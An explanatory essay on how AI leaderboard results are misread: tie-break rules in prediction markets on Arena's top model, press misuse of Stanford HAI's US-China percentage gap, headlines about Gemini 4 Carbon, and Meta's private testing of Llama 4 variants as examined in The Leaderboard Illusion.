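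A contest may need one winner because it has one prize to award or one system to recommend. Grouping can still produce a single winner when the evidence is strong. The four Chinese regions, for example, led the PISA science table by 37 points and would be alone in the top group under any sensible rule. When several competitors share the top group, the organisers can use a tie-break that they announced in advance, such as the lowest running cost, or draw lots. Everyone can then see how the winner was chosen, and the published result still shows that the evidence didn't establish which of the leaders was best. WMT's recommendation of Hunyuan doesn't need a tie-break, because a newcomer looking for a model to build on needs a good one with open weights, and it matters little whether another was slightly better.

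## Prediction markets that pay on first place

Every month, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which AI model or company will be first on Arena's text leaderboard. A contract pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The ranking is noisy but the payout must be definite, so both venues break ties with rules published in advance.

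Polymarket's contracts name companies, and Kalshi's monthly contracts name models. The figures below come from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

| Month | Polymarket paid | Polymarket volume | Kalshi paid | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | gemini-3-pro | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.2 million |
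| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | no listed model | $1.7 million |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million | claude-opus-5-max | $155,000 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2 million | no listed model | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | no listed model | $97,000 |

From August 2025 to October 2026, Polymarket's monthly markets drew about $202 million and Kalshi's about $12 million. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because Kalshi counts each traded contract at its $1 face value, even if it sold for two cents.

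High trading volume doesn't mean a close race. In Polymarket's October 2025 market, traders exchanged $1.1 million of contracts on Microsoft, compared with $417,000 on Google, the winner (Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*).

### The tie-breaks in order

Kalshi publishes the terms for its named-model contracts in *TOPMODEL*. Polymarket's wording for the end of 2026 appears in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

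| Step | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best Rank (UB) | Best place in the Rank column |
| 2 | Higher Arena score | Higher Arena score, including unrounded values |
| 3 | More votes | Company name first in alphabetical order |
| 4 | Earlier release | |

Suppose that on 31 December an Anthropic model and a Google model share first place with exactly the same score. The Anthropic model has 4,000 votes and the Google model has 27,000. Kalshi pays on the Google model because it has more votes, while Polymarket pays on Anthropic because its name comes first alphabetically.

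A trader who tried to hedge across the two venues could lose both bets. Suppose the trader bought Google on Polymarket for 55 cents and the Anthropic model on Kalshi for 40 cents, expecting to collect $1 whichever company won. Because of the tie, the trader would lose all 95 cents, while someone who bought the opposite pair would collect $2.

The example assumes that Arena lists both models as first. Arena's rank column now gives each model a separate place, so its software might arbitrarily list one of the two above the other. Polymarket would then follow that order in its first step and not use the alphabetical tiebreak.

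Two models can tie on their printed whole-number scores, even though their unrounded scores are very unlikely to match exactly. For two equally good models with intervals of ±10 and ±5, the widths for Google's Carbon and Argon in November 2026, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, and the printed scores would match about 7% of the time. If the unrounded scores were 1530.4 for the Anthropic model and 1529.6 for the Google model, both would print as 1530. Polymarket would pay on Anthropic for its 0.8-point lead, which implies winning 50.1% of votes between the two. Kalshi's terms refer only to the "Arena Score". If that means the printed number, votes break the tie and the Google model wins.

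Polymarket's earlier rules, as of October 2025, also broke tied scores by alphabetical order without mentioning unrounded values. A named-model contract in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* used the alphabetical order of the full model name, including suffixes such as "-thinking". If the scores were equal, the ordinary version of a Claude model would beat its thinking version because the name without the suffix sorts first.

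### Contracts that still cite Rank (UB)

Arena replaced Rank (UB) with the raw rank in November 2025, but contracts have kept the old term. Robinhood, a brokerage that offers contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges, used it in *Best AI in Jan 2026* and again in August in *Best AI this week*. DeFi Rate's account of Kalshi's December 2026 rules also lists Rank (UB) as the first step.

The outdated term makes no difference to a contract on which model is first. The highest-scoring model always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own. Other models may share that rank, but Kalshi then picks the one with the highest score, which is also first by raw rank. The winner would have been the same even when Arena still showed ties.

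The change from Rank (UB) to raw rank matters for contracts that require a sole first place. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract on whether a company will have a top-ranked model before a given date, a model tied with another doesn't count. With Rank (UB), a leader with an interval of ±6 had to be more than 10 points ahead of a rival with an interval of ±4 to avoid a tie. The raw rank shows a sole leader however small the gap, so the same condition would now be much easier to meet.

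Robinhood's market *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* also required a "sole #1 ranked AI model", checked every day until the end of 2025. Arena changed its rank column about seven weeks before that deadline. If ranks were read from the new column, a company could have met the condition in December with a lead that would have counted as a tie in October.

### When a shared first place is enough

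Polymarket offered a 2025 contract with the same title as Robinhood's but treated ties the opposite way. According to Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a company could win by tying for the highest Arena score. That market drew $1.8 million.

Arena's October 2025 table, in which four models shared first place, shows how far the wording can change the result:

| Condition for a payout | Companies that would meet it |
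|---|---|
| Sole first place by Rank (UB) | None |
| Highest score, shared or not | Google |
| First place by Rank (UB), shared or not | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |

Two of the four models were Anthropic's, which raises another problem. Read literally, Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms deny a payout on a company whose own two models tie for first, even if no rival ties with them. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* avoided this by requiring a Chinese model to be first "alone" by Rank (UB), unless all the models sharing first place were Chinese.

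Under Polymarket's 2026 rules, a company still wins if its model ties for first in Arena's Rank column, according to Struct's *Will Mistral have a #1 AI model by December 31 2026*. But that column no longer shows statistical ties, so the clause now has almost no effect. If the contract had used the best rank in Arena's rank spread, Alibaba would have qualified on the August 2026 table with Qwen3.8-Max, which was fifth by score.

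### How settings change the bet

The monthly contracts use the text leaderboard with style control removed, so Arena doesn't adjust the scores for the length and formatting of answers. The default page, which has style control on, showed Carbon 7 points ahead of Argon on 22 November 2026. For 24 November, DeFi Rate gives Carbon 1539, Argon 1528 and Neon, a third Google model, 1523, so Carbon led Argon by 11 points.

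Some of that difference may come from two more days of votes, but a shift of 4 points could reverse a smaller lead, such as Carbon's one-point lead on software questions. Polymarket has treated the setting as a separate question, with its own December 2025 contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. Even the 11-point lead would fall just short of statistical significance if the two models' intervals were still ±10 and ±5. Kalshi would still pay contracts on Carbon in full and contracts on Argon nothing.

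The tie between Carbon and Argon hardly matters to Polymarket's traders because Google makes both. It can be clear which company has the best model even when it isn't clear which model that is. On the August table, the top four models were all Anthropic's, and none was clearly the best.

In October 2026, Kalshi listed only three models and none of them finished first, so every contract settled No, while Polymarket paid on Google. The same thing happened in July and September, when Polymarket paid on Anthropic. A trader who bought all three of Kalshi's October contracts would have lost everything, even if they correctly predicted that Google would win. Polymarket's named-model contracts handle this with an "Other" option for any unlisted model (Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*).

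Kalshi and Polymarket can also reach different results because they check the leaderboard at different times, Kalshi at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and Polymarket at noon. If Arena added a new leader at 11 a.m., only Polymarket's result would change. Under Kalshi's terms, revisions that Arena makes after the contract expires don't count. Polymarket's December rules exclude models that Arena marks "AutoEval", a condition that DeFi Rate doesn't list for Kalshi.

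If the leaderboard is offline, Polymarket waits until it returns, while Kalshi may decide the payout itself. In a filing with the US futures regulator, the CFTC, Kalshi describes dividing the money fairly between the two sides of a contract when missing data make the outcome impossible to determine.

### Is a tie-break fair?

The case for these tie-break rules is that traders need to know exactly what they are buying. Alphabetical order doesn't have to measure quality, because traders can read the rule beforehand and adjust the price they are willing to pay. A trader who loses an alphabetical tie-break therefore has no more cause for complaint than one who loses a coin toss.

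Vague rules have led to disputes in other prediction markets. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of 2025, then disagreed about whether a quiet release to a few testers counted (Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025)). The question went to a vote. When Cardi B danced onstage at the Super Bowl, Polymarket decided that this was a "performance", while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). A rule that goes from rank to score to votes leaves less room for such disputes.

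A bet needs a definite payout, but several outcomes can share it, so the claim that a bet must have one winner is the weaker part of the defence. A venue could pay 50 cents on each of two tied models, or pay $1 on every contract for a joint leader, as Polymarket does in some of its markets.

Extending this to statistical ties would be harder. If a market had divided $1 equally among the four models that could have been first on the August table, three Anthropic models would have accounted for 75 cents and Alibaba's Qwen for 25 cents. Qwen would have qualified largely because its interval was wide, so traders would be betting on the precision of the scores as well as the scores. Paying on the highest score is probably the better rule for a bet, provided nobody mistakes the payout for a finding about quality.

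### Odds as evidence of who is best

The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 made that mistake in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026), which treated Polymarket's odds as the market's judgment of each company's strength in developing AI. On 13 October 2026, those odds gave Google a 70% chance of having the "best AI model" that month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%.

Google won the October contract, but the price reflected only the chance that its model would be first on one leaderboard, with one setting, at noon on 31 October. A company could be almost certain to finish first with a model barely better than its rival's, or even slightly worse. At one minute to noon, the contract for a company whose model leads by one point should trade at nearly $1, because the order is very unlikely to change in a minute. Uncertainty about which model is better doesn't affect the payout, so traders have no reason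 to include it in the price.

OpenAI looks much stronger in a Kalshi market on another leaderboard, LiveBench's coding average. The market is due to settle on 31 December 2026. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led that leaderboard with 85.99, while OpenAI had four of the top six places, with a best score of 83.94 (商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026)). Traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight said a possible new Codex model from OpenAI was the most likely thing to change the race.

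The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi hadn't listed would finish first, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. This was plausible because the unlisted company Abacus.AI was already fifth. If the panel was right, the nine prices should have added up to about 90 cents.

Prices reflect what traders expect, including new releases that current scores don't cover. But they may leave out what the best-informed people know, because some of those people can't trade. Robinhood's weekly contract, for example, bars anyone who works for the source of the ranking or holds important unpublished information about it. The scores and intervals for Carbon and Argon are better evidence of which model is better than the odds are.

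## Press reports of who leads

Kalshi and Polymarket have to name a winner because they have to pay out bets. Journalists don't have to, but many reports still present a narrow gap as a lead, while others treat a clear gap as if it had closed.

Both mistakes appear in the reporting of one figure from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Stanford HAI compared the March 2026 Arena scores of the best American and Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. Stanford HAI described the 39-point gap as a 2.7% lead, and news outlets repeated the percentage.

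### Why 2.7% has no meaning

The 2.7% American lead is 39 points divided by a score of 1,464. Arena's scale has no fixed zero, so the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the scores would predict the same votes as before, but the lead would fall to 39/2,464, or 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the lead would rise to 8.4%. Similarly, 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

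It is unclear which score to divide by when stating a lead as a percentage. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led GLM-5, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), by 49 points. This lead appears as 3.3% in the list of highlights and 3.4% in the main text. Dividing 49 by the higher score gives 3.3% and dividing it by the lower score gives 3.4%, which probably explains the discrepancy.

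The expected win rate depends only on the gap between two scores, wherever the scale's zero is set. With a 39-point lead, Opus 4.6 should win 55.6% of the votes against Dola-Seed, counting each tie as half a win. If a third of the votes were ties, users would prefer Opus in about 39 votes out of 100 and Dola-Seed in about 28.

### How news outlets used the figure

Fortune (2026) reported the gap as both 39 Arena points and 2.7%. Readers who know the scale can convert the points to a win rate, but most readers will look at the percentage, which looks like a difference between two test scores.

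Several outlets treated the 2.7% gap as a difference in percentage points. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures come from tests such as MMLU, the mathematics test MATH and the programming test HumanEval, according to crypto.news. There, a gap of 17.5 percentage points means that one model got 17.5 more questions right out of every 100 than the other. The 2.7% isn't a share of questions or votes, so it can't be compared directly with the older figures.

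In the same series, the gaps on the three tests were 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points by the end of 2024, according to crypto.news. The 2.7% figure can't validly be compared with these gaps or with those from 2023. The first comparison would suggest that China had fallen further behind on two of the tests, and the second that the gap had collapsed.

The Next Web put the American lead at "less than three percentage points", and AlgeriaTech reported "2.7 percentage points on the Chatbot Arena benchmark". Arena's scores imply expected vote shares of 55.6% and 44.4% for the two models, a gap of 11.2 percentage points, which is about four times as large as reported.

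Other reports misstated what the number measured. Stark Insider (2026) described it as a lead on a "basket of benchmarks", although it comes from a single leaderboard based on users' votes. Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* reported a score as a lead, saying that OpenAI's GPT-4 "led by more than 1,300 Arena points". GPT-4 had scored more than 1,300 points in May 2023, when the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 1,300-point lead would mean winning about 1,800 votes for every one lost. The headline also reads as if China were ahead.

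The United Nations University's summary, *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, says that six companies are within 25 points of each other. Stanford HAI had written this of only four: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). The next sentence of Stanford's highlights adds Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) and places all six in "the top tier", so the two groups are easy to confuse. The six span 79 points, more than three times the range in the summary. With a 79-point lead, Anthropic would be expected to win 61% of votes against DeepSeek, compared with 54% for a 25-point lead.

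Another problem with the list of six is that it leaves out ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed scored higher than the best models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. A reader who relied on the list would conclude that the best Chinese model was Alibaba's, 54 points behind Anthropic's, even though the same chapter gives the gap as 39 points.

All these writers were explaining the AI Index to other people, working from the report itself or a summary of it. Their articles show that even people who write about AI for a living can mistake an Arena percentage for a test score, but a handful of articles can't show how common such misreadings are among the public.

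### A closed gap of 39 points and a lead of 8

Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Caixin Global (2026) put "near parity" in its headline, and Fortune wrote that China had "nearly closed" the gap. But in the same list of highlights, Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened". The Arena scores behind the two verdicts are very similar:

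| Comparison | Date | Lead in Arena points | Percentage reported | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US over Chinese models | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
| US over Chinese models | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Closed over open-weight models | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Closed over open-weight models | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57.0% |

The gap between American and Chinese models and the gap between closed and open-weight models had both almost disappeared, then grew to several times their smallest size. Stanford HAI reached different verdicts on them because it compared the Chinese models' position with 2023, when they were far behind, and the open-weight models' position with 2024, when they had nearly caught up. By the standard it used for open-weight models, the American lead over China had also reopened. The Next Web's article ends by calling the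 performance gap "2.7% and shrinking", but the gap was nearly eight times as large in March 2026 as in February 2025.

The 39-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed in March was almost certainly real. Stanford HAI printed the Arena scores without intervals, but the width of an interval depends mostly on the number of votes. In IT之家's table of 16 November 2026, models with about 4,000 votes have intervals of ±10, those with 13,000 to 16,000 have ±6, and those with 20,000 to 37,000 have ±5. Even if Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed had only 4,000 votes each, the interval for the difference would have run from 25 to 53 points. The gap would have been a statistical tie only if each model had an interval of about ±28, which corresponds to about 500 votes.

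Chance could much more plausibly explain the 8 points between the top two companies. Stanford HAI wrote that Anthropic "leads at 1,503, followed closely by xAI (1,495)". If both models had intervals of ±6, the interval for the difference would be ±8.5 and the models would be statistically tied. With intervals of ±5, the lead would be barely significant. An 8-point lead means winning 51.2% of votes against the other model, so even a real lead would hardly matter to users.

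Stanford HAI thus used "leads" for a gap that might have been noise and "effectively closed" for one nearly five times as large. Its account of February 2025 is also inconsistent. It put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 5 points behind OpenAI's o1 in one passage, but wrote in another that DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems on Arena. A 5-point gap would be a statistical tie unless both models had well over 40,000 votes. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI criticised widely used benchmarks for not reporting statistical significance.

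"Effectively closed" is defensible, but "narrowed" would have conveyed the change without implying that nothing was left of the gap. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 1,322, more than 320 points ahead of any Chinese model, so it could expect at least 86% of the votes against one. A fall from 86% to 55.6% is large, and a reader who concludes only that China has largely caught up since 2023 is right. Stanford HAI's other phrase, that the gap stayed "in the single digits", is less informative than it sounds. On a score of 1,464, anything up to 146 points is a single-digit percentage, and a model with a 146-point lead wins 70% of votes.

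### One article with a winner and a tie

The IT之家 article of 16 November covers the first week of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Arena's overall table. The headline was that Carbon had stormed to the top on its debut, but according to the text, Carbon and Argon were tied for first because their scores, 1526 and 1522, were within the margin of error.

The article's text is right. The intervals were ±10 and ±5, so the interval for Carbon's lead ran from about −7 to +15 points, which includes zero. The article also states that any difference within the margin of error counts as a tie, which most coverage leaves out.

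IT之家 didn't always follow its rule that models with overlapping intervals are tied. In the web development table, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1838 ±21 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1815 ±12. These intervals overlap, but the article called the 23-point lead a clear advantage. The lead itself has an interval of ±24, so testing the difference directly also gives a tie, though barely. Fable 5.2 had only 1,215 votes, which makes its score less certain.

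A headline about Google as a company would have been better supported. Argon led the best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Wonder, by 11 points, with an interval of ±8. But Argon had already taken first place at the start of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, so Google's lead wasn't new in November. Carbon's move past Argon was new, but the votes didn't establish that Carbon was better.

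DoNews reported in a 25 November headline that the Gemini 4 models had swept the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard. By then Google's Neon had joined Carbon and Argon. In the article, 杨 gives Neon and Muse Wonder the same score, 1512, and attributes Muse Wonder's fourth place to win rates. The sweep therefore depended on how Arena ordered two models with the same printed score.

### Headlines about Carbon

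Google had announced Carbon on 28 October, before the model appeared on Arena's overall table. The launch stories relied instead on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines nine tests. Carbon scored 59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives no interval for these scores, but the company's description of a slightly later version of the index allows a rough estimate of how much a few tasks can change them. In that version, four coding and science tests with between 40 and 132 tasks each make up half the index. One of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks and counts for 15% of the index, so solving five more tasks would raise a model's index score by 1.07 points, which is more than Carbon's published lead.

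If a model solves about half the tasks in those four tests, the choice of tasks alone gives its index score a standard error of up to 1.5 points. Artificial Analysis runs each of these tasks several times, which reduces the noise in the model's answers. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models tested on the same tasks has about the same standard error as a single model's score. If that error is only 1 point, the interval for Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 would run from about −1 to +3. Rounding adds uncertainty because printed scores of 59 and 58 could be almost equal or nearly 2 points apart.

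Five news searches for Gemini 4 Carbon, covering the launch and the following weeks, returned eleven headlines besides IT之家's. Four of the searches included words such as "tops", "first" or "beats", so the sample overrepresents headlines that name a leader compared with news coverage as a whole. Eight of the eleven headlines put Carbon or its model family at the top of a ranking, and none of the eleven mentioned statistical uncertainty.

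Some of the eight told readers which ranking they meant. Artificial Analysis named its own index, 杨 named Arena's text leaderboard, and Levytam (2026) came close to naming one in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*. Others made much broader claims. Constantin (2026) turned one ranking into several in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Franzen (2026) put Google first in the world in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. 爱范儿, in *刚刚，Gemini 4 Carbon 正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), and 快科技, in *谷歌最强模型Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布* (2026), also used headlines that had Google's model returning to first place in the world. Both Chinese outlets reported the one-point margin along with the claim.

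"First on the Intelligence Index" is true because it describes the highest observed score, but a one-point gap can't support "first in the world", which sounds like a claim about which model is best. Artificial Analysis itself made a weaker claim in the body of its announcement, that Carbon was cheaper to run than Opus 5.5 for "comparable overall intelligence".

Of the eight headlines, only ClawBeat's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026), reproduced from the newsletter The Rundown, included a hedge, and it was about how long the lead would last. The caution was justified, because by 10 November Franzen was already describing Carbon's launch results as "then-industry leading". But "for now" implies that Carbon was clearly ahead at the time and that only a new release could change this.

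### What a headline has to name

Journalists have a good case for naming a leader. A headline has room for one claim about something that happened, and an explanation of standard errors would tell most readers nothing. Carbon moved to the top of the index, and the company that compiles the index announced it as the new number one, so a reporter who repeats that is reporting accurately. The highest-scoring model is also usually the best single guess at which model is best.

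A headline can name something other than a winner, which weakens the case for naming one. Dent (2026) covered the same launch in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* by naming what Google said had improved. When the model became publicly available, Franzen (2026) led with its price in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*. 字母榜 (2026) asked in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* whether Carbon could restore Google's reputation. Even Franzen's launch headline included a warning that access was limited, which mattered more to most readers than one point on an index, since few of them could use the model.

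The press can also report a tie as news. According to 字母榜, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared first place on the Intelligence Index in April 2026. Reporters had no difficulty describing a tie when the printed scores were equal. In October, "Google catches up with Anthropic and OpenAI" would have been as short as the headlines about a new number one, and better supported by the scores of 59, 58 and 57. For the AI Index, "Users prefer top US model to China's in 56% of votes" would have fitted in the same space as a headline about 2.7%.

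Reporters can recognise a tie more easily when the ranking organisation publishes its uncertainty. Arena shows an interval beside every score, so IT之家 could see that Carbon and Argon were tied by comparing their intervals. Reporters who covered the Intelligence Index on launch day had three whole-number scores and an announcement with "#1" in its title. To find out whether the lead was statistically meaningful, they would have had to look up the size of each test and estimate the error themselves.

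## Llama 4 and private testing before release

A developer that wants to be the new number one in such headlines can build a better model or submit more versions of the one it has. Submitting more versions works well when the leaders are close, and the developer decides how many chances it gets. Suppose a company has ten equally good variants, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 5 points, about what 4,000 votes provide. Because of the winner's curse, the highest of the ten scores will be 7.7 points too high on average, which is more than Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon in November 2026.

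Suppose a rival has a single model that is truly 7 points better. With one entry, the company would finish ahead 16% of the time. If it could publish only the best of its ten scores, its model would still be 7 points worse but would finish ahead about 54% of the time.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because private testing helps the company find a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of the ten will score about 17 points above the average variant, and roughly 14 of those points will come from better quality rather than luck.

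### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This version ranked second, but it wasn't the one people could download. Meta had "optimized" it "for conversationality", according to AiNews.

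Testers soon found that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than on Arena. On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was customised for human preference. The downloadable version came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

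Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised ones, and the tested model's name ended in "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. However, readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the free version. Arena apologised and changed its rules.

Luck can't explain a fall of 30 places. If each score had a standard error of 5 points, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model on Arena won 58% of votes against the 20th in early 2026, which implies a gap of about 56 points. Voters must have liked the experimental version of Maverick a good deal more than the released one. Length and formatting explain only part of this difference, because the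 experimental version still ranked fifth with style control on (The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*).

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Soon afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined Llama 4 alongside other models. It combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Its authors came from several universities, a non-profit laboratory and Cohere, a company that competes on Arena.

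*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and one from the startup Reka, based on a sample of 5,800 battles in early 2025. Another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Arena published a score only for the version a company released, so outsiders don't know how the other variants did or how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

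"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that the practice predates Llama 4. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model regained the lead on 21 November. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in a week, so it was probably testing several versions at once. That is a reasonable guess, but the dates alone don't prove it.

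The paper's simulation of the gain from private testing is less convincing. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20, although more variants should produce a larger gain. The result depends almost entirely on the spread of the simulated variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a spread of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27. With a spread of 5 points, 20 variants would produce a gain of 9 points.

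"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a small experiment from March 2025, in which Arena received two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without being told they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The intervals were about ±21, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. A company that could publish the higher score and discard the lower would rank above those four models without improving its own.

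*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test of two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap has an interval of about ±34, so it is just large enough to be statistically significant. These two versions probably did differ in how much voters liked them.

### Unequal access to votes

Arena also gave some companies far more data than others. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI could appear in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but it officially listed only 47 models as retired.

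Extra battles narrow a model's confidence interval, and they also give its developer a larger sample of what Arena's users ask. Some 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To measure how much training on such data helps, the authors trained a small Cohere model on three mixtures of data and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. An AI judge compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

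| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-style prompts but did not improve its general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how many points the training would add on Arena itself, where people vote.

### Arena's reply and the points still disputed

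LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure because the simulation's spread was chosen arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This estimate is plausible, since it is very close to the gain expected by chance from picking the highest scorer among 50 equally good variants with a standard error of 5 points. LMArena calls such gains minimal, but 11 points is more than the gap between first and second place in many of Arena's tables.

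LMArena also argues that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive, but the speed depends on whether it keeps the test votes. If it discarded them at release and started again, the expected bias would be zero, as Hays and colleagues point out. If it pooled old and new votes, a 7.7-point bias would still be about 3.8 points when the model had as many new votes as old ones, and the press would already have covered the launch by then.

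LMArena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality. That is correct, but it doesn't address the objection that a company could choose between two such scores. Willison had the same complaint about Arena's first response, in which Arena stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. Critics wanted the other scores too, but LMArena said it "makes no sense" to show scores for unreleased models, according to TechCrunch. Even publishing the number of versions tested would help readers, since the expected inflation depends on that number.

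The dispute over the share of open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and together they make 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

The two sides still disagree about ArenaHard and about fairness. LMArena notes that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters. The authors answer that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but this might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. On fairness, LMArena had published its testing policy in March 2024 and says any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The authors believe only some developers knew they could submit several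 variants. Even if everyone knew, the policy favoured companies with many variants to test, and LMArena agrees that larger laboratories submit more.

### The policy in 2026

Arena still allows private testing. The table compares its current policy with the paper's five recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant |
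| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Show models where extra votes would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Pre-release scores keep the "preliminary" label until the model has "enough" new votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many that is or whether the old votes still count. The policy is stricter than the plan in LMArena's 2025 reply, which would have applied the label only to developers testing more than ten variants in parallel.

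The rules would also have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, which now lists only publicly available models, apart from brief early releases. For an early release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and public models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. A company may still tune a model to please voters as long as it releases that model. Arena also gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so developers who test privately still get extra data.

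### Who pays Arena

Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. It launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million (The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026)). It raised $150 million in January 2026, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm (LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*), and another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)).

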